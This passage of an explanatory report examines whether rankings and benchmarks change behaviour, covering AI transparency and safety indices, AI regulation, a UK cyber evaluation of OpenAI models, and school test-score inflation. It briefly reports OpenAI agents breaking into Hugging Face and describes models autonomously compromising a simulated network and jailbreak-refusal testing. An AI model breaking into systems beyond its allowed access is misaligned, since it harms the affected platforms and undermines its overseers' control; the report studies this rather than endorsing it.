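At the first review, in January 2026, benchmark results counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judgement for 35 and users' assessments for 25. The ministry kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, and dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. NC AI's score was too low. Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, had scored well enough to stay, but its model processed images with a component from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model. The ministry decided this broke the requirement for a home-grown model.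 It then reopened the contest to fill the vacancy.

Scores on shared tests thus helped decide which companies got public support, a much more concrete effect than a mention in a national strategy. Still, these scores made up less than half of the total, and a political aim overrode the total for one of the biggest competitors. The 95% goal also tied the programme to whatever the chosen benchmarks covered. A team that was good at something the benchmarks left out, such as Korean legal language, would have had to rely on the experts and users to notice.

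### Separating an effect from an announcement

To show that a ranking caused a policy, a researcher needs some idea of what the government would have done without it. The simplest source is documents with known dates. If a draft law or budget request predates the ranking, as with No Child Left Behind, the ranking did not inspire it. Minutes and internal memos can also show whether officials chose a measure to raise a score or cited the score afterwards to defend it.

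Comparing scored reforms with similar unscored ones is more systematic. Suppose a ranking covers business registration but not the rules for closing a business. If R is the number of reforms in a year, a rough estimate of the ranking's effect is

(R scored, after − R scored, before) − (R unscored, after − R unscored, before)

Suppose scored reforms rise from 12 to 20 after the ranking begins, while unscored reforms rise from 10 to 13. Governments were evidently reforming more in general, which accounts for three of the eight extra scored reforms, and the other five are attributed to the ranking.

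The calculation goes wrong if governments merely shift effort from unscored reforms to scored ones. Suppose scored reforms rise from 12 to 17 because officials abandon five unscored ones, which fall from 10 to 5. The formula then gives an effect of ten, although the total number of reforms has not changed. Researchers should therefore report the total as well. A ranking that only shifts effort has still changed policy, but in the way Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict, by drawing effort away from unmeasured work.

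Changes in method offer another test. When an index's publisher alters its weights or adds indicators, some countries fall without having changed anything themselves. If ministers react to rank itself, those countries should then introduce more of the scored reforms than countries whose rank stayed the same. AI indices change their methods often enough to make this test possible. It would require a dated record of AI laws, budgets and appointments in many countries, coded by whether each index rewards them. The record would also have to cover what happened afterwards, because a government can publish an AI strategy in time for the next edition and never fund it.

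## Do evaluations change what AI companies do?

Two organisations have scored many of the same AI companies several times, one since 2023 and the other since 2024. Their results suggest that companies release more information when researchers ask for it and publish the answers. But some companies later withdrew information, and the largest companies weakened their most demanding safety promises despite poor grades.

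### Scoring companies on transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Researchers from several American universities run it. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the latest version, 34 cover what went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. The index scores only disclosure, so a company that reported high energy use would earn the same point as one that reported low energy use.

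Two researchers separately scored every indicator in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) and agreed on 89% of their judgements. Companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points. Six companies have appeared in all three editions of the index.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
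|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The researchers based the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index on what ten companies had already made public. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, hoped that comparing the companies with their competitors would "motivate them to improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

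*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported that companies' average score had risen by 21 points in seven months. The indicators had not changed, but this time the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and 14 did. The companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of it was trivial, such as a statement that a company used no human labour to create its training data, but several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. This is the best evidence that an evaluation has changed what AI companies do, because they published the information in direct response to the researchers' questions.

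Companies that started with the lowest scores gained the most. AI21 Labs rose by 50 points and Amazon by 29, while Meta rose by 6 and OpenAI by 1. Kelley and Simmons' theory of social pressure predicts this pattern, but low scorers also had more points they could easily gain.

### Why the average fell

In 2025 the average score dropped by 17 points. Much of the drop came from scoring a different set of companies. Newcomers xAI and Midjourney got 14 points each, and the 2024 leader, which had scored 85, was no longer included. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points, from 55 to 49.

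The test had also become harder. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and kept only nine unchanged. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Some companies, however, became more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but in 2025 it did not name one. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Mistral, a French company, fell from 55 to 18.

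The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies can easily ignore a voluntary index, but the researchers can still score them from public documents, as they did with Anthropic and xAI. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December.

IBM's score, by contrast, rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history. The researchers had supplied examples describing the information they wanted. IBM's answers closely followed the format of these examples, but they also provided the information. IBM disclosed, for instance, that one of its models had cost about $10 million to build.

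### Grades for safety

The AI Safety Index covers much more than disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has published four editions of the index. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. Seven experts read the evidence on each company and gave letter grades for the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then across areas.

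| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Letter grades exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score of 2.28 in July 2026 earned a C, 0.02 short of a C+. The institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military work, so a company's grade could fall even if the company had not become less careful.

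In February 2025, Meta published its first safety framework, which sets out how the company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. A deadline explains the timing better than the F the index had given Meta two months earlier. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies had promised to publish a framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. xAI, which had made the same promise, published a draft that month.

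The institute also sends companies a survey. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered it for the December 2025 edition. Five of nine answered in 2026. xAI, which had a D, failed to respond for the first time since the index began, while another company with a D, probably Meta, started or resumed answering.

These changes are minor compared with the companies' retreat from their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+. Answering a survey takes a company a few days' work, but pausing might let its rivals overtake it, and a slightly better grade is little incentive to take that risk.

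Some indicators also give companies a reason to dismiss a low grade. One rewards them for answering the institute's survey. Another rewards them for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with a ban even if its safety tests were excellent.

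### How a score reaches a company

Customers could pressure a company with bad results by buying from a rival. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States, working in research, policy or product development, about their use of benchmarks. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few outside academic research trusted a score enough to base an important decision on it.

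A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it adopted. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another interviewee described colleagues working late to fix a model whose results had fallen just before a release. But a software developer had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on a benchmark. An engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people.

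The researchers recruited many participants through personal networks and referrals, and nearly all of them were men. The interviews also date from September 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Still, the finding fits a pattern in the transparency scores. Five of the largest American developers, including Google and OpenAI, scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but see little benefit in reaching the top.

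Business customers seem to have more influence than the public. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards. Stanford HAI attributes differences in transparency mainly to each company's own priorities rather than industry-wide incentives. The gap between the two groups suggests that customers affect those priorities. It does not show that buyers read the index, since a bank could ask IBM for the information directly.

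Evaluations probably also influence companies through their employees. After the 2024 edition, some companies set up internal procedures for answering the researchers, and in 2025 they had four to six weeks to collect information from different teams. Kijima and Lipscy found something similar in schools, where officials seemed to benefit from preparing for a test before anyone saw a score. An employee who has long wanted to publish a policy can also mention that a rival has already earned a point for doing so.

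Press coverage makes a poor grade more embarrassing. After the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with companies' weakened safety pledges rather than their rankings, which was probably more useful to readers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs. There is much less evidence about investors. They may well consult public benchmark results, but a model's abilities are more obviously linked to future revenue than its maker's whistleblowing policy is.

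Regulators can turn a researcher's indicator into a legal requirement. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the first transparency index for the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. Bommasani was also one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. So an index can affect even a company that ignores its score, because a government may later ask the same question.

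### From voluntary tests to legal duties

The AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to test them and reduce those risks. A company can sign the Code of Practice to show how it will comply, or demonstrate compliance in another way. The Code requires rigorous evaluations with three properties:

- Internal validity means that the result is true of the test itself, and does not come from a fault such as leaked questions.
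- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model will behave outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the evaluation with the same methods can get the same result.

External validity is the most demanding of these. Before relying on a model's poor score on multiple-choice questions about viruses, a company would need good reason to think that the model would also fail to help someone in a real laboratory. School testers have long debated whether test results carry over to real situations, and companies must now address that question to comply with the law.

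The duties took effect in August 2025, and the EU could impose penalties from August 2026. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed the whole Code and xAI had signed part of it. Those eight scored about 11 points higher on average than the other five, but Wan and colleagues think the Code came too late to have made companies more transparent that year. The Code may have influenced the content of their policies. For example, Google added harmful manipulation, which the Code lists as a systemic risk, to its safety framework.

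American states have focused on the frameworks themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

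Laws that require companies to follow their published frameworks could make those promises more reliable but also vaguer. Companies have a reason to avoid exact thresholds, because an outsider could easily show that they had crossed one. The Future of Life Institute found that several large developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. Companies score higher on the institute's index for having both, so these omissions suggest that they may have been responding more to the laws than to the index.

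The White House has secured voluntary commitments from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The commitments follow an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before the government decides which controls are adequate.

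### The UK's cyber test and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Governments can also check a company's own assessment of its model. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be in several areas, and its highest level is "Critical". OpenAI gives a model this rating for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

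The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, to test for such abilities. Earlier networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one had "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A security firm helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

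| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months on the network and expected it to last much longer. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results bear most directly on the second route to that rating, an attack on a well-defended target. But the network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. Irregular, another evaluator, got less dramatic results from the older Astra model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded on 39% of "Hard"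 challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on none of the "Elite" ones.

It is unclear whether the British test changed anything at OpenAI. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched the model with a "Critical" rating, so the company may have seen the results in time to use them. But OpenAI had already said, based on its own tests, that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra. The institute's 1 December report therefore made the rating more believable, but there is no sign that it led OpenAI to choose that rating. The evidence of influence would be much stronger if the institute had found a model more dangerous than its developer had said and the developer had then raised the model's rating.

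The rating seems to have changed how OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, though not whether it did. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and its tests of them when it realised that the model might be at the "Critical" level. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers might also read "Critical" as proof of the model's power, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason not to hide the rating.

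### Other reasons for companies to change

OpenAI had another reason to tighten its safeguards. In July 2026, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the statement where it discussed the "Critical" level, OpenAI pointed out that Astra had not been involved. A company might well add safeguards after such an incident, whatever its test results or grades.

Lawsuits can discourage openness. Authors and publishers have sued several AI companies for using their work as training data, so a company that lists its data sources may give plaintiffs evidence. Wan and colleagues cite this litigation as a reason for secrecy about data. They also suggest that companies worry that publishing risks could make them liable. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies disclosed tests of what their models could do, but only four both tested for risks before release and published the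 results when the model came out.

The effect of the transparency index is hardest to separate from that of regulation, because the researchers designed some of the 2025 indicators to match a form about training data that the EU requires companies to complete. If scores on those indicators rise in the next edition, the law will probably be the main cause. A rise on indicators that no law covers would be better evidence that the index influences companies, especially among companies that were not facing a major lawsuit or incident.

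An experiment could isolate the effect of publishing a score. The researchers could privately tell each company how it did on all 100 indicators but publish the results for only 50, chosen at random, until the next edition. Suppose that companies then met 50% of the published indicators and 46% of the unpublished ones, up from 40% in both groups. Publication would account for 4 points of the 10-point rise in the published group, and private feedback, new laws or anything else that affected both groups would account for the other 6. With 13 companies, there would be 650 results in each group, far more than a comparison of nine overall safety grades would provide.

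As with scored and unscored reforms, the researchers would have to check the total across both groups, in case companies had only moved effort from one to the other. They would also have to withhold half their findings for a year, which would be awkward for an index meant to promote transparency.

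## Do higher test scores mean better schooling?

A school can raise its mathematics scores by teaching children more mathematics or by preparing them for the particular test. To find out which happened, researchers look for a second test of the same subject that nobody had a reason to prepare for. If pupils know more mathematics, scores should rise on both tests, but if they rise only on the test that carries rewards and penalties, much of the gain is probably score inflation.

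Most of this research comes from the United States, which has a convenient second test, the federal National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP tests a sample of pupils in each state and gives no score to any pupil or school, so teachers gain nothing by drilling pupils for it.

### Texas and Kentucky

In the 1990s, pupils in Texas had to pass a state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school. The state also used the results in judging teachers and principals, and sometimes in setting their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains on the TAAS with gains on NAEP over similar four-year periods.

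Koretz and Sheila Barron had asked the same question about Kentucky in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998). Kentucky's test had consequences for schools but not for pupils. The table gives the gains in standard deviations. The Texas ranges cover different ethnic groups.

| State, grade and subject | Years | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, grade 4 reading | 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
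| Kentucky, grade 4 reading | 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Kentucky, grade 4 mathematics | 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Kentucky, grade 8 mathematics | 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Kentucky's reading gain on its own test was very large for two years of schooling, but its NAEP scores did not rise. Koretz later called the state's gains "bogus" in an interview with Education Week (2008). *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) surveyed the state's teachers and found that they gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for the early gains than they gave improvements in knowledge or skills.

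The two Texas tests also led to opposite conclusions about inequality. On NAEP, white pupils in grade 4 scored about one standard deviation above black pupils in reading in 1998, a slightly wider gap than in 1994. On the TAAS, the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast. This difference may be partly because the TAAS was too easy for the strongest pupils, who could not score any higher. But such a ceiling would also have held down the state's overall gains, so it cannot explain why they were so large.

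Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS. Schools that did well on one of the three usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between school averages. But the correlation between school averages on TAAS mathematics and on the other mathematics test was only 0.02. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that 20 schools from one part of a large state are a weak basis for conclusions about Texas. Still, a parent choosing among those schools by their TAAS results would have learned almost nothing about how they did on the other tests.

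The study did not establish why the test results diverged. Klein and colleagues suspected narrow test preparation, because Texas published its questions after each round and the next year's looked much the same. They also found that some of the progress was real, since Texas fourth graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations in mathematics on NAEP, well above the national gain.

Another RAND team, led by David Grissmer, had praised Texas a few months earlier for its NAEP results. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reports that the critical paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which Texas governor George W. Bush was a candidate. The two papers conflict less than the headlines suggested, because a state can have fairly good schools and still report inflated gains. Grissmer's team compared Texas with other states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds, while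 Klein and colleagues compared two tests within Texas.

Kentucky's later results were more encouraging. By 1998 it was one of only three states whose grade 4 reading scores on NAEP were significantly higher than in both 1992 and 1994 (Hoff and Manzo, 1999). Critics pointed to the pupils who had not taken the test. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, exclusions had risen from 4% to 10%, and Kentucky's scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, stayed flat throughout the decade. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher then used results from the state's own test to estimate how the excluded pupils would have done, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. So reading in Kentucky may well have improved by 1998, although the scores from 1992 to 1994 greatly exaggerated how early the improvement came.

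### How large the gap usually is

Texas and Kentucky attracted researchers because their gains looked implausibly large, so their score inflation was probably worse than average. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) gives a fairer estimate. It compared state tests with NAEP across the country from 2009 to 2024, excluding cases where a state changed its test between the years compared. On average, state scores rose 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. An earlier study of 26 states put the difference at 0.08 for 2003 to 2005.

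On an unchanged test, 0.05 standard deviations every two years would add up to 0.2 over eight years. That is roughly the effect of a good education reform, but far below Kentucky's gap of 0.79 in only two years. Some of it may not be inflation, since a state test may cover material that pupils have learned but NAEP leaves out.

NAEP is also a rather noisy check on any one state. Reardon and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation among states' two-year NAEP trends is measurement error. CRESST (2003), an American research centre on testing, warned that comparing trends on two tests is useful only when the disparity is very large. The gap in Kentucky's early reading gains easily meets that standard, but a small gap in a single state would not.

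### Promotion, probation and cheating in Chicago

From 1996 Chicago held back pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 who failed to reach a minimum test score, and put schools on probation if too few pupils met the national norm. The economist Brian Jacob reported in 2005 that scores then rose sharply, by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations above the earlier trend. But younger pupils made no comparable gain on a separate, low-stakes state test.

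Jacob examined the answers question by question and attributed the gains mainly to test-specific skills and greater effort by pupils. Teachers also placed more children in special education, which could keep those children's scores out of the results, and spent less time on science and social studies. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this shift of effort.

Some teachers changed their pupils' answers. Jacob and Steven Levitt, another economist, looked for classes in which many pupils had the same unlikely string of answers and the average score jumped one year and fell back the next. In 2003 they estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. Cheating became more common in low-scoring classes when the stakes went up. The city later retested a group of classes under supervision. The suspected classes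 lost roughly a year's worth of progress, while classes with large but apparently honest gains kept most of them.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* takes such findings as support for a different theory, that lax security rather than high stakes inflates scores. Lake Wobegon is a fictional town where all the children are above average, and critics invoked it in the 1980s when nearly every state reported above-average scores. The security argument has some force in Texas, where teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils. The paper also objects that early evidence for inflation came from an experiment in a school district that the researchers did not name, so nobody else can check it.

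Cheating on Chicago's scale is too rare to explain the main results, though. If teachers in 5% of classes cheated enough to add a full year of learning to their pupils' scores, the city's average would rise by only a twentieth of a year. Drilling pupils for the test can be done within the rules, so it can happen across a whole state. Lax security makes cheating easier, but teachers have little reason to cheat unless something depends on the score.

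### When pressure raised real learning

Inflation does not fully explain higher test scores, because stricter states also improved more than others on NAEP mathematics. *Test-Based Accountability* (Loveless, 2005) describes a study in which Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb rated how strongly each state held schools to account. Between 1996 and 2000, the share of grade 8 pupils who reached at least the basic level in NAEP mathematics rose more in stricter states. The result held for black, white and Hispanic pupils, and after Carnoy and Loeb allowed for how many pupils each state excluded.

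Strict states may have differed from lenient ones in other ways. Thomas Dee and Jacob dealt with much of this problem in a 2011 study of No Child Left Behind. The act changed little for states that already had similar systems when it became law, so Dee and Jacob compared NAEP trends in those states with trends in states that had no such system. By 2007, the act had raised grade 4 mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations. They found some improvement in grade 8 mathematics, especially among low-achieving pupils, but none in reading.

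A gain of 0.23 on a test that teachers had no reason to prepare for is good evidence that children learned more mathematics. It is less clear why reading did not improve. One common explanation is that children learn mathematics almost entirely at school, while their reading depends more on what they do and hear at home. The same law could therefore have raised learning in mathematics but only state test scores in reading. It did not change what happened in subjects that neither test covered.

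### Who is missing from the sample

Few of these tricks would work on PISA, because teachers do not see the questions in advance and have little reason to drill for them. A government that wanted a better score would find it easier to influence which pupils take the test.

Leaving out a small group of pupils can change a country's ranking. If a share x of pupils would have scored d points below the others, their absence raises the average by x × d. For example, if the missing pupils would have scored 100 points lower, leaving out 5% of pupils raises the average by 5 points, and leaving out 11% raises it by 11. Either increase is enough to move a country several places in the middle of the table, where scores are close together.

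Sweden excluded about 11% of its pupils from PISA in 2018, more than twice the usual limit of 5%. Many were recent immigrants whose schools judged their Swedish too weak. The OECD accepted the explanation that Sweden had taken in an unusual number of refugees, and kept the country in the rankings. After journalists questioned the figures, Sweden's National Audit Office investigated and concluded in 2021 that schools had very probably excluded pupils who should have taken part. This put the improved 2018 scores, which ministers had welcomed, at least partly in doubt. The schools had no obvious motive to deceive anyone, since PISA does not publish results for individual schools, and may only have been trying to spare some pupils a difficult test.

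The OECD was stricter with two countries in 2015. Argentina's list of schools was incomplete, so the OECD would not compare the country with others and reported a separate result only for the city of Buenos Aires. The OECD left Malaysia out of its main comparisons because only about half of the schools originally chosen took part, short of the 85% standard. Critics suspected that the weaker schools had stayed away. The fall in Malaysia's reading score from 431 in 2015 to 415 in 2018 supports this, but its mathematics and science scores fell by only 5 or 6 points and stayed well above their 2012 levels.

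The OECD left the United Kingdom out of its main tables in 2003 because too few English schools and pupils had taken part. In 2022 participation in England again fell short, but the OECD published the UK's results with a warning that they might be too high. The 2003 decision shows that the rulings did not simply favour rich countries. But a warning in a footnote has little effect on headlines, and a country that narrowly fails the standards loses much less than one removed from the table.

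PISA tests only 15-year-olds who are in school, so it misses some teenagers even when a government follows every rule. Montse Gomendio, who ran Spanish education policy as secretary of state and later worked at the OECD, criticises the programme for describing Brazil, Mexico and Vietnam as equitable when many of their 15-year-olds have left school. In *PISA*, Gomendio (2023) adds that one equity measure misrepresents Spain. PISA's analysts treat it as a good sign that scores vary more within Spanish schools than between them. But Spanish schools make many pupils repeat a year, so a school can have 15-year-olds in several grades, and this alone makes scores within it vary.

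A country can also lose points by doing the right thing. Suppose that 70% of its 15-year-olds are in school and average 420 points. It then persuades another 15% to stay, and these pupils average 340. The new average is

(70 × 420 + 15 × 340) / 85 ≈ 406

The score falls by 14 points although nobody has learned less, and the teenagers who stayed in school have probably learned more. Kijima and Lipscy found that enrolment rose when countries joined international tests, so this kind of improvement could appear as a decline in the next round.

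### How hard the pupils try

A pupil who gets nothing for a good score may not try very hard. The economist Uri Gneezy and several colleagues tested this with about 700 pupils at a few schools in the United States and Shanghai. The pupils had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from earlier PISA rounds. Just before they began, some of the Americans received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for each wrong or missing answer. Some pupils in Shanghai got an equivalent offer in Chinese money. Nobody knew about the payment in advance, so it could not have affected how much they had studied.

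The American pupils did considerably better when they stood to lose money, attempting more questions and getting more of them right. In Shanghai the money made no difference, perhaps because pupils there were already doing their best. In their 2019 paper, Gneezy and colleagues calculated that the same increase in effort across the United States would have added 22 to 24 points to the country's PISA mathematics score and raised its 2012 ranking from 36th to about 19th. By the OECD's own conversion, that gain is equivalent to more than a year of learning.

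The projected rank assumes that only American pupils start trying harder, and it extends the result from a few schools to a whole country. The experiment that Bergbauer and colleagues cite, which also used PISA questions, found no significant effect of money. If Gneezy's result is even partly right, however, it undermines comparisons of countries more than comparisons over time. Pupils who always make the same halfhearted effort will lower their country's score by a similar amount in every round, so the trend will still be accurate even though the gap between the United States and Shanghai will be too wide.

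### What countries neglected for a global goal

PISA's effect on subjects outside the test is hard to measure, because few countries test music or civic education in a comparable way. A UN target gives clearer evidence of what governments neglect. In 2000 the United Nations adopted the Millennium Development Goals, eight aims for poor countries to reach by 2015. The education goal was for every child to complete primary school, with no equivalent for secondary school.

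In a 2019 paper, James Bisbee and three fellow political scientists studied enrolment in 114 countries and found that governments shifted from secondary education to primary education, the only one of the two that counted towards the goal. The shift was largest in countries that were neither democratic nor open with information. Voters and journalists in a democracy can see what their government is neglecting and complain about it. Where they cannot, officials have more reason to satisfy the international agencies and less reason to worry about what the agencies don't measure.

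This may have been the right choice for the poorest countries, since children must finish primary school before starting secondary school and a government with little money cannot pay for everything at once. But judging these countries by the goal alone would have missed some of what they gave up. The finding also complicates Kijima and Lipscy's more positive result on secondary enrolment, because international attention may encourage governments to expand whichever part of schooling it covers while neglecting another.

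### Twenty-five years of PISA

Gomendio objects more simply that the tests have not worked. After almost two decades of PISA, average results in OECD countries were no better than at the start. In the latest round, the average reading score across the OECD fell by about 15 points between 2022 and 2025, or about three quarters of a school year. Sawchuk reports that pupils in most industrialised countries read less well than three years before, though the United Kingdom held steady. The OECD itself, in its foreword to the results, refers to "the steady erosion of reading skills". Schleicher reports in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* that the OECD average in science fell by 7 points between 2015 and 2025.

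These results weaken the claim that comparison improves schools, but they make the test itself look more trustworthy. If ministries had learned to inflate PISA scores as Texas inflated its own, the averages should have risen. Instead, the organisers have published a decline, even though they have an interest in showing that their programme works. Falling scores could still hide some inflation if pupils' real skills had fallen further, and some of the decline could reflect pupils making less effort on a test that doesn't count, but there is no rise like the one in Texas.

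Policy can fail even when the test behind it is accurate, because a government may ignore the results, draw the wrong lesson from them or lose a fight with people who oppose reform. Gomendio gives the example of class size. PISA's results suggest that smaller classes do little for a country's scores, and the OECD has advised governments to accept larger ones and spend the savings on better teachers. Many countries kept cutting class sizes anyway. Gomendio blames teachers' unions, which gain members when schools hire more staff. Parents also tend to like small classes, so the unions probably needed to apply little pressure.

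The flat average also doesn't show what would have happened without PISA. All OECD countries now take part, so there is no similar group of rich countries to compare them with. Gomendio mentions the global recession and the rise of social media as possible causes of decline, and the pandemic came later. If these lowered scores by 20 points and PISA-inspired reforms raised them by 10, the average would fall by 10 even though the reforms worked. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened. But the record does rule out the most hopeful view, that publishing comparisons is enough to produce steady improvement.

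### Who bears the stakes

In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) ask of any test who is holding whom to account, and how. The answer explains much of why the distortions differ. Kentucky's pupils faced no penalties for their results, but its schools had something to lose, and that was enough to inflate scores badly because teachers decided what to do in class every day. In Chicago, where both pupils and schools had something to lose, pupils tried harder, which did them no harm, but some teachers tampered with the answer sheets.

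Ministers have the most to lose from PISA, though they never meet the pupils or see their answers. Gomendio writes that politicians treat it as "a high-stakes exam", but worried ministers have no quick way to raise the score. They can tolerate a convenient sample, favour the tested subjects or present the results favourably. Ho and Polikoff associate coaching and cheating with schools and teachers, and unrealistic expectations and mistaken explanations with the leaders above them. A low score doesn't show whether a school failed to try or lacked support, so ministers and teachers can each use it to demand more from the other.

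PISA scores would be less protected from distortion if governments pressed individual schools to raise them. The OECD already offers PISA for Schools, a version of the test that lets individual schools compare themselves with other countries. A head teacher who uses the result only to plan next year's lessons has little reason to distort it. But if a ministry paid bonuses for high scores, teachers would have the same reasons to drill their pupils as teachers in Kentucky had, and some of those pupils would later be in the national PISA sample.

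## Do higher benchmark scores mean better or safer AI?

Researchers exposed score inflation in Texas and Kentucky by checking scores on a second test that teachers had no reason to prepare for. AI researchers use the same method more easily, because they can write new questions and give them to a model the same day. In 2024, the best models did about as well on new arithmetic problems as on old ones. But in late 2026, two Chinese models lost 13 to 16 points on coding tasks after small changes to the requirements.

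### Publishing only the best result

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If S is a model's score, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S(A) − S(B)) / 400))

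A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

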